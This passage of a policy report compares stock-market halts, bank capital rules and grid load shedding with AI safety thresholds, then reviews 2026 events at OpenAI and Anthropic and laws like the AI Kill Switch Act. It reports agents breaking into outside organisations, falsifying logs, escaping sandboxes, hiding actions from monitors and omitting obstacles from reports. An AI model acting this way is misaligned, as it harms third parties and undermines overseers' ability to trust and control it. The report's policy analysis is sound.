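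China's thresholds were almost the same as the falls that stopped American trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 4.5% at the first halt and 7.2% at the second. American exchanges had abandoned those thresholds partly because they were close together and because the second closed the market for the day. Both features may have encouraged people to sell after the first halt. Under the present US rule, the market closes for the day only if the index falls another 13 percentage points after the first halt, compared with two in China.

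Some economic models support the magnet effect. In a 1994 model by the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders who fear a halt bring their trades forward, which can make the halt more likely. "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", a later paper by Hui Chen and co-authors, compares the same simulated market with and without a halt. According to MIT Sloan's description of the paper, the halt generally lowered share prices and made a fall to the threshold more likely. Both results depend on assumptions about how investors behave. Models in which traders have unequal information, such as one by Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein (1991), are more favourable to halts.

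Evidence from real markets is mixed. In a 2003 study, David Cho and colleagues analysed five-minute price changes on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which then limited each share's daily movement to 7%. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one. Mainly panic selling would more likely produce the opposite pattern. Daily price limits also differ from halts, because trading can continue at the limit. Studies of China's four days disagree, and halts on only two days provide very little data.

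Analyses of the US trading halts of March 2020 also conflict. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, examined individual trades and quotes and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March before turning back, and never reached the 13% threshold on the four days with halts. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has not yet approached under these rules.

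Most of the March halts are a poor test of the magnet effect. Three came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had no time to watch the index approach the threshold and react. On 16 March the index crossed it one second after trading began. The market slid towards the threshold over a couple of hours only on 18 March. The evidence is therefore weakest for a slow approach to a long halt, which is the case that matters most, and China's experience suggests that the magnet effect is a real danger in that case.

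Something similar could happen with AI. A developer that expected a regulator to suspend its model for six months might hurry to finish a training run first, or move the work abroad. A suspension of a few hours would give it much less reason to do so. Secret thresholds might reduce the rush, but people could not check whether officials applied them honestly.

### Capital thresholds for banks

Prompt corrective action is a US banking rule that contains nearly all the parts of a response class. Congress adopted it in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, in which regulators had let many insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover. Those lenders had little left to lose and often took larger risks. The rule took away much of the regulators' freedom to wait. It is meant to deal with capital shortages early and so limit losses to the deposit insurance fund, according to CLMR's *Government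 Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*.

A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Regulators compare several measures of capital with thresholds, and the worst result generally determines the bank's category. The table uses the simplest measure, the leverage ratio, which is core capital divided by total assets.

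| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches; no dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulator must also take further steps, such as forcing a sale of shares or a merger, or replacing managers; limits on executives' pay |
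| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulator must normally put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

The lowest category uses tangible equity, a stricter measure that excludes most intangible assets, such as goodwill. Regulators can delay closing a bank in this category, but they must document why another course would better protect the insurance fund. A category's measures end when the bank has rebuilt enough capital to leave it, not on a fixed date.

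Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $50 million in capital, a ratio of 5%. If it records $12 million of losses on bad loans, its capital falls to $38 million, its assets to $988 million, and the ratio to 3.8%. The bank then has to stop paying dividends and write a recovery plan. But if its managers have not yet admitted that the loans are bad, the ratio remains 5% and neither requirement applies.

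The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appears before its capital falls, according to American Banker's *GAO*. It also found that a bank below the capital thresholds may be beyond rescue whatever regulators do. Among banks that failed after 2008, those that had gone through prompt corrective action cost the insurance fund about as much as those that had not. This comparison understates the rule's benefits because it leaves out any bank that the rule saved, but it shows that for many failing banks the trigger came too late to save money.

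Regulators with several measures can also rely on the wrong one. An audit published by the FDIC, the agency that insures deposits, found that the capital requirements in its corrective orders did not always keep banks adequately capitalised under the 1991 rule. The auditors recommended that supervisors consider both the leverage ratio and ratios that account for the risk of a bank's assets.

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 while still in the top capital category, which was based on ratios from quarterly reports. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, but accounting rules kept most of those losses from reducing its regulatory capital. Customers could move their money in minutes. According to the Federal Reserve's review, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to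 ask for over $100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

AI companies' capability thresholds have a related problem, because a test before release, like a quarterly bank report, describes one moment and can miss what has not yet surfaced. Banking also has an advantage over AI, since accountants and regulators have debated the definition of capital for decades and outside auditors check the figures.

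### Disconnecting customers to save a power grid

Power grids use the fastest responses of the three fields. The frequency of the current stays near a fixed value, 50 hertz in Europe, only while power stations supply as much electricity as customers use. If a large station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, other stations disconnect to protect their machinery, and the whole grid can then collapse.

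To prevent this, grid companies install relays, automatic switches that measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it falls to preset levels. This is called load shedding. In continental Europe, the first customers lose power at 49 hertz. More are disconnected in steps down to 48 hertz, by which point the relays should have cut roughly 45% of demand. European rules allow a relay 150 milliseconds to operate once the frequency reaches its setting. The relay does not need to identify which power station failed, so attribution causes no delay.

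The system worked in Great Britain on 9 August 2019, when a wind farm and a gas power station lost output almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, the first British threshold, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, or roughly 5% of demand. The grid returned to its normal frequency in about five minutes, and local companies reconnected the customers within about 45 minutes. But as in the Flash Crash, uncoordinated protective systems caused some of the disruption. Some trains near London shut down because their own protective software reacted to the drop in frequency, and a number could not restart until a technician arrived.

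Load shedding failed to prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The final report of a 49-member panel, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of causes, including poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of power stations. Voltage, the electrical pressure on the lines, had risen too high. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, relays began disconnecting customers as the frequency fell at 12:33:19, and the power lines to France and Morocco disconnected two seconds later.

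The relays worked as intended but could not correct excess voltage. Cutting off customers can even raise voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages. The threshold, speed and authority to act were all in place, but engineers had designed the response for a shortage of power. An AI response class that disconnects an agent from the internet would fail in the same way against an agent doing its damage inside the company's own network.

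### Conditions for a working trigger

The fast triggers all rely on a continuously measured metric. The S&P 500 is updated every second and relays constantly monitor grid frequency, so a crossed threshold is detected almost immediately. AI companies can measure some things this well on their own machines, such as an agent's commands, spending and network connections. They have no comparable way to measure a dangerous capability that tests have missed, or harm that an agent does in another company's systems.

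Even a continuous metric is only useful as a trigger if it tracks the danger. Trading volume was a poor guide for the mutual fund's program in 2010, and frequency was the wrong quantity for detecting excess voltage in Spain. An AI system may also interfere with the measurement. People already manipulate share prices and banks delay admitting losses, but a power station's operators have no reason to falsify the frequency. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their records, so a network log that agents cannot edit is a better basis for a trigger than an agent's own account of what it did.

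Someone must also have the authority and the practical ability to act. An exchange can halt trading on its own system, and a grid company controls the switches to its customers. An AI developer has similar control over agents on its own machines, though OpenAI at first overlooked one running version in July. Nobody has such control over a model that users can download. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to investigate the July breach, the model's Chinese developer could not have switched it off. A trigger for such models would have to apply to whoever rents out the computers, which might mean several companies in different countries.

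Reversible measures can have low thresholds because a mistaken halt does less harm (the C in the false-alarm calculation). A 15-minute trading halt delays a sale, and the British customers were reconnected in under an hour. Closing a bank is hard to undo, so Congress reserved it for the lowest category and gave regulators up to 90 days. Suspending an agent's credentials is also usually reversible if nothing essential depends on the agent. AI therefore meets this condition better than the first two, as long as the first response is to suspend an agent rather than delete a model.

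Finally, people have to revise the trigger as they learn. American market halts first stopped trading in October 1997, nine years after their adoption, and did not do so again until 2020. Exchanges had decades to adjust the thresholds in a market whose basic design changed slowly. AI systems change within months, so a threshold could become obsolete before anyone had used it, and waiting for real emergencies would be far too slow a way to learn.

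Exchanges also test their trading halts before emergencies. The organisations that distribute their market data test the halt messages four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two of these tests. Preparation for one test revealed that the exchanges had different plans for reopening the day after a full closure, and they agreed on a common procedure before anyone needed it. AI developers could run similar drills by staging a harmless alarm and timing how long staff take to stop every copy of an agent. Knight Capital could have discovered in such a drill, while the market was closed, that its $2 million limit did not stop any trading.

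## What AI companies did when their own thresholds were reached

American stock exchanges had trading halts in place for nine years before the halts first stopped the market. AI developers' safety commitments were tested sooner. OpenAI published its first safety thresholds in December 2023, and by August 2026 it had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that might have crossed the highest one for cyberattacks. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause a few months earlier. The two companies' conduct in 2026 is the best available evidence on whether an AI developer will keep a commitment that has become expensive.

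### How a frontier safety policy works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Staff first run automated tests, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence, asks for expert testing if it wants more evidence, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development because it could do severe damage while still inside the company.

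For cybersecurity, the Critical rule contains most of a response class:

| Part | OpenAI's rule for Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|
| Metric | Automated hacking tests and expert assessments |
| Threshold | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
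| Who may act | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; management decides |
| What they may do | "Halt further development" |
| End or review | When OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level; no fixed date |

The last part is the weakest because, read literally, it lets OpenAI end the halt by writing a standard, although another passage requires safeguards that actually reduce the risk. The threshold is also open to dispute, since someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

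Measuring a model's hacking capability is itself risky. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. Its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind, and Anthropic's models were also running without their normal cyber safeguards when they broke into other organisations. A hacking test needs strong containment before anyone knows how capable the model is, whereas a relay can measure a power grid's frequency without endangering the grid.

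Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading developers agreed to publish similar policies and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

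The first warnings came in spring 2025, when Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which the company had set below the danger level to leave time to prepare. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model, although it did not think the behaviour it had found posed a major new risk. Both companies acted early, but neither had to give up a release. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) objected in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Google alone had set the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do next.

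### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February, separating what the company will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. It no longer promises to stop training a model that crosses a danger threshold, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

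Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world might become less safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that continuing without full safeguards carries a 2% risk of disaster, that a careless rival in the lead would carry a 3% risk, and that only the leader is dangerous. Pausing then reduces the risk only if the rival has less than a two-thirds chance of taking the lead.

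The argument is valid, but the company that wants to continue is also the one estimating all three numbers. Its rivals can reason in the same way, so nobody pauses even if everybody would accept a joint pause. In June, four days before it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. According to Quartz (2026), it added that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

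Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. His argument suggests that companies should have tried to make the promise binding on everybody in 2023, when keeping it required little sacrifice, though it does not refute Anthropic's claim that pausing alone would be futile in 2026.

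Anthropic's second reason for removing the pause was that capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Ambiguity is a serious problem for any trigger, but it could justify a lower threshold with a margin for error as easily as it justifies removing the pause. Newman and colleagues recommend such margins.

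In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a promise that lapses when competitors refuse to match it offers the least protection when competition is fiercest. That is also when the company is most tempted to break it, the problem Kydland and Prescott described. The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise.

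OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, but a narrower one. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had made the announcement.

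The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, all within 134 days. Stock exchanges also had to change their thresholds several times, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself. But the exchanges needed the SEC's approval to make their rule permanent, whereas Anthropic can change its policy on its own.

### OpenAI reaches its highest cyber level

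OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Acting on a finding within a day is fast for any institution, and a written threshold probably helped. Staff knew which capability to look for, and managers would have found it difficult to explain away a result that already had a name.

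OpenAI took a milder measure than the one in the framework. Instead of halting all further development of Astra, it let work continue wherever the new controls were in place. The company could defend this on the grounds that it had only failed to rule out the capability, not found it, and that the new controls were arguably the standard that would end a halt. Neither defence is unreasonable, but only OpenAI judged whether they were valid.

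OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. The company was therefore designing safeguards for the Critical level while already working with a model that might need them. Planning them a year earlier would have been easier and would have given outsiders something to compare with what the company did.

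On 1 September, 26 days after the first finding, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all made public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

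OpenAI then limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and prepared a more restricted version for general release, which began two days later. When tested with requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, the restricted version refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other layers of defence against requests that get past the model. The company also warned that its monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It accepted those false alarms so that it could keep the monitors' threshold low.

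Another test copied the conditions of the Hugging Face breach and tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise, and OpenAI cannot easily rule that out. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers Astra highly aware of when it is being evaluated.

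### Pauses that no capability threshold required

At both companies, the first training pauses of the year followed incidents. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI halted its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

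The framework did not mention such a pause. Its thresholds concern a model's capabilities, and OpenAI had published none for actions a model had already taken. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alarms, announced in August, filled part of this gap.

On 20 September an agent in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, agents had been on the internet for eleven days before an alarm led OpenAI to stop its tests. The faster response in September is the clearest sign in the year's record that preparing in advance saves time, though the figures come from OpenAI.

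OpenAI then went further than its rule, which covered only the activity that had raised the alarm. Managers stopped training and evaluation of all the company's most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, they had teams of agents try to break out of the research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents found unknown flaws through which they could escape and reach the internet. Stopping only one run would have left the others exposed to these flaws.

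OpenAI decided by itself when to end the pause. It resumed training on 1 October, without internet access, but did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they found in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

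In late September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to release in October. The company said the model did not reliably stay within its authority and did not tell users well enough what work it had done. Neither reason involved a capability threshold. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

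According to the safety documentation that thezvi quotes, the new model did about as well as the original Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. The new model may still be better than GPT-6.1, but without a published passing score, outsiders can't tell whether it met the original standard or the standard was changed.

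Anthropic also paused, although it had dropped its promise to do so. On 31 August it disclosed that it had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models broke into outside organisations (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Such conditions stop impatient managers from ending a pause early, if someone else checks that they are met.

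In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. The company would begin the first stage of training its next model in January instead of November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. This delay was the only stop of the year that came before any specific problem, and no written threshold required it either.

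| Action | What prompted it | Did a written threshold require it? | Time to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work | Critical level not ruled out, 6 August | Partly; the rule for confirmed cases was a halt | Within a day | Astra released in September |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber abilities | Critical level confirmed, 1 September | Yes, but OpenAI chose the safeguards | 26 days after the first finding | GPT-6.2 Astra, also Critical, released |
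| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks | Hugging Face breach | No | Announced 29 days after OpenAI traced the breach | Ended; largest run restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | Agent reaches the internet, 20 September | Only for the activity that raised the alarm | Same day | Ended 1 October; no internet access in training |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on authority and reporting | No | – | GPT-6.2 Astra released 17 November |
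| Anthropic pauses some training | Breaches disclosed on 30 July | No | Announced 32 days after the disclosure | Ended after several weeks |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No particular incident | No | – | Delayed until January at the earliest |

In July, stopping a test took hours. OpenAI now has a central control that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, though it does not shorten the time taken to decide to give that order. The control does not rely on each project having built its own switch. At their average pace, the July agents would take one or two actions in 35 seconds.

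OpenAI is also shifting the burden of proof to developers. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any major reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. These are structured arguments from evidence, like those used in aviation.

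### Whether the policies work

The Astra case is the strongest evidence in favour of fixing responses in advance. OpenAI looked for a dangerous capability because it had promised to, published an unwelcome result within a day and spent weeks adding safeguards before release. Written policies also make a retreat visible. Critics could object to Anthropic's change in February because they could compare the new text with the old one.

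Such policies also spread, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He claims that recruits who choose Anthropic for its safety practices push other companies to copy them. There is some documentary evidence of the copying, but not of his explanation for it. OpenAI acknowledged in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. GovAI adds that company policies were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

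It is much less clear that the policies caused the pauses. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had a written rule to halt development at the Critical level, and Anthropic had just dropped its equivalent. Both companies stopped some training for weeks after their agents had broken into other people's systems. The incidents and the publicity explain the timing better than the written commitments do, though two companies are a tiny sample and the policies may have shaped habits that mattered later.

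Capability thresholds are meant to trigger a response before harm occurs, and OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement show why this is difficult. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released at the High level for self-improvement, where its framework requires only tighter security. The framework requires a halt at the Critical level. One way to reach that level is for AI to cut the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keep it there for several months. This could be confirmed only after months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. The alternative test, a superhuman AI researcher, should give earlier warning but has no numerical threshold.

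Competition also puts pressure on companies that pause, though perhaps not overwhelming pressure. OpenAI says its pause put it at a disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers were applying comparable standards. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, 11 days after they began trading, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price has many causes, but investors plainly did not treat the delay as a disaster. The same report cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have lost then.

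Newman and colleagues want outsiders to help set the thresholds and check the results, as regulators do for food and medicines. Companies have made some progress on outside checking. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who have access similar to an employee's. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor who found a breach could embarrass the company but not force it to stop.

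Both leading developers now ask for limits that would also bind their rivals. Amodei wants legislation to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His company, Anthropic, dropped a similar pause in February, but the reason it gave, an objection to pausing alone, is consistent with his proposal.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed shared standards under which any developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. They left open who would enforce the standards. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity is a convenient metric because it is continuous and takes little computation. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,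 concedes that scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. The scores OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

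## Laws, bills and official guidance that set responses in advance

California already enforces a weak version of the binding limits that Altman and Amodei now want. Under SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, a large AI developer must publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. The framework binds the developer only until the developer rewrites it, much as Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. The developer must then publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

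Lawmakers have otherwise concentrated on incident reporting. Several laws and codes set how soon a developer must report a serious incident to the authorities, but few give anyone the power to stop the system that caused it. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create that power.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

| Text | Incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
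|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | EU AI Office |
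| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Covered incident | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The EU code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

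These deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't speed up detection or attribution. OpenAI did not link its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, a five-day deadline on 25 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, before any of those dates. A short deadline would have helped more in the Medicare case.

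How a law defines an incident can matter more than its reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company whose agents had falsified a few log entries could argue at length that the falsification did not meet this test.

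### Who can order a stop

A report gives officials information but no new power. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot suspend a model under SB 53, and New York's law likewise relies on financial penalties. The European Commission can go further under the AI Act, which lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to products on the European market, and it is less clear that the Commission could use them to stop an internal test.

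Congress has not passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model, but the US government has used export controls to do so. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, writes that the government had concluded the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. He describes the directive as a blunt trade instrument with no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent procedure.

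Opponents of a new law could cite the same episode as evidence that existing powers are enough, since the models did go offline. But an official who uses a power from trade law avoids the limits a legislature would have debated for an AI emergency, such as what evidence is needed and how quickly the company can appeal. Lieu's argument should therefore appeal to people who fear government overreach as well as those who fear AI.

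### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

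The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. A lawyer at Reed Smith told TechTarget that the revenue threshold is very high and that few companies will reach it.

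The first threshold is set in dollars, so the amount of computing needed to reach it will change as prices change. Suppose a developer trained a model using 60 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. The computing cost $120 million, so the bill covers the model. If the price later falls to $1.50, the same computing would cost $90 million, which is below the threshold. The bill does not specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price, so the model might no longer be covered even though it is just as dangerous. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered systems and companies every year, and could correct this then.

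Downloadable models are a larger gap. A developer that only publishes a model's weights may not be offering a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism". When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers release weights, but even under a broader definition, a developer could not switch off other people's copies.

An order would require a covered incident. There are four kinds, and each counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

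- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- behaviour that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights

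The bill's categories of concealment and loss of control are very broad. Under a literal reading, an agent that hides a failed step from a log has concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and did this in one of every 10,000, the company would have 100 covered incidents to report every day. A court might read the bill more narrowly, since its examples of loss of control are mostly serious. But the bill introduces those examples with "including", which normally means that other cases count too, and its clause on concealment has no examples.

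On the literal reading, the Secretary would nearly always have grounds for an order against a large developer, and the main restraint would be that the measure must be proportionate. Justice Jackson's worry about officials who gain power by declaring an emergency would then fully apply. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the trigger had been met, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

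### From throttling to shutdown

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. A separate clause lists the steps of the graduated response: slowing the system or reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

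These graduated measures are for cases where there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, so a company could use them before anything had gone badly wrong. The sponsors describe the graduated framework as something the bill would establish (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the Secretary would only have to "consider" requiring companies to have these measures, and could decide against it and still comply with the text.

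The emergency order has a stricter trigger. The Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", and may then order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require no damage, so the Secretary could act against a system that had disabled its monitor before it hurt anybody. A test showing that a system could disable its monitor would not be enough.

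The order clause lists the four basic capabilities but not throttling. Throttling is probably still allowed, since the clause introduces its examples with "may include" and an official who can shut a system down can presumably also order something milder. The omission matters more in practice, because if the rules had never required a company to build a throttle, the Secretary might have to choose between stopping the system completely and doing nothing. Lieu criticises the June directive for that same choice.

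After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The bill requires these steps "as soon as practicable" rather than within a fixed number of hours, though an order could presumably set a deadline. Officials must then verify compliance through audits, inspections or technical records.

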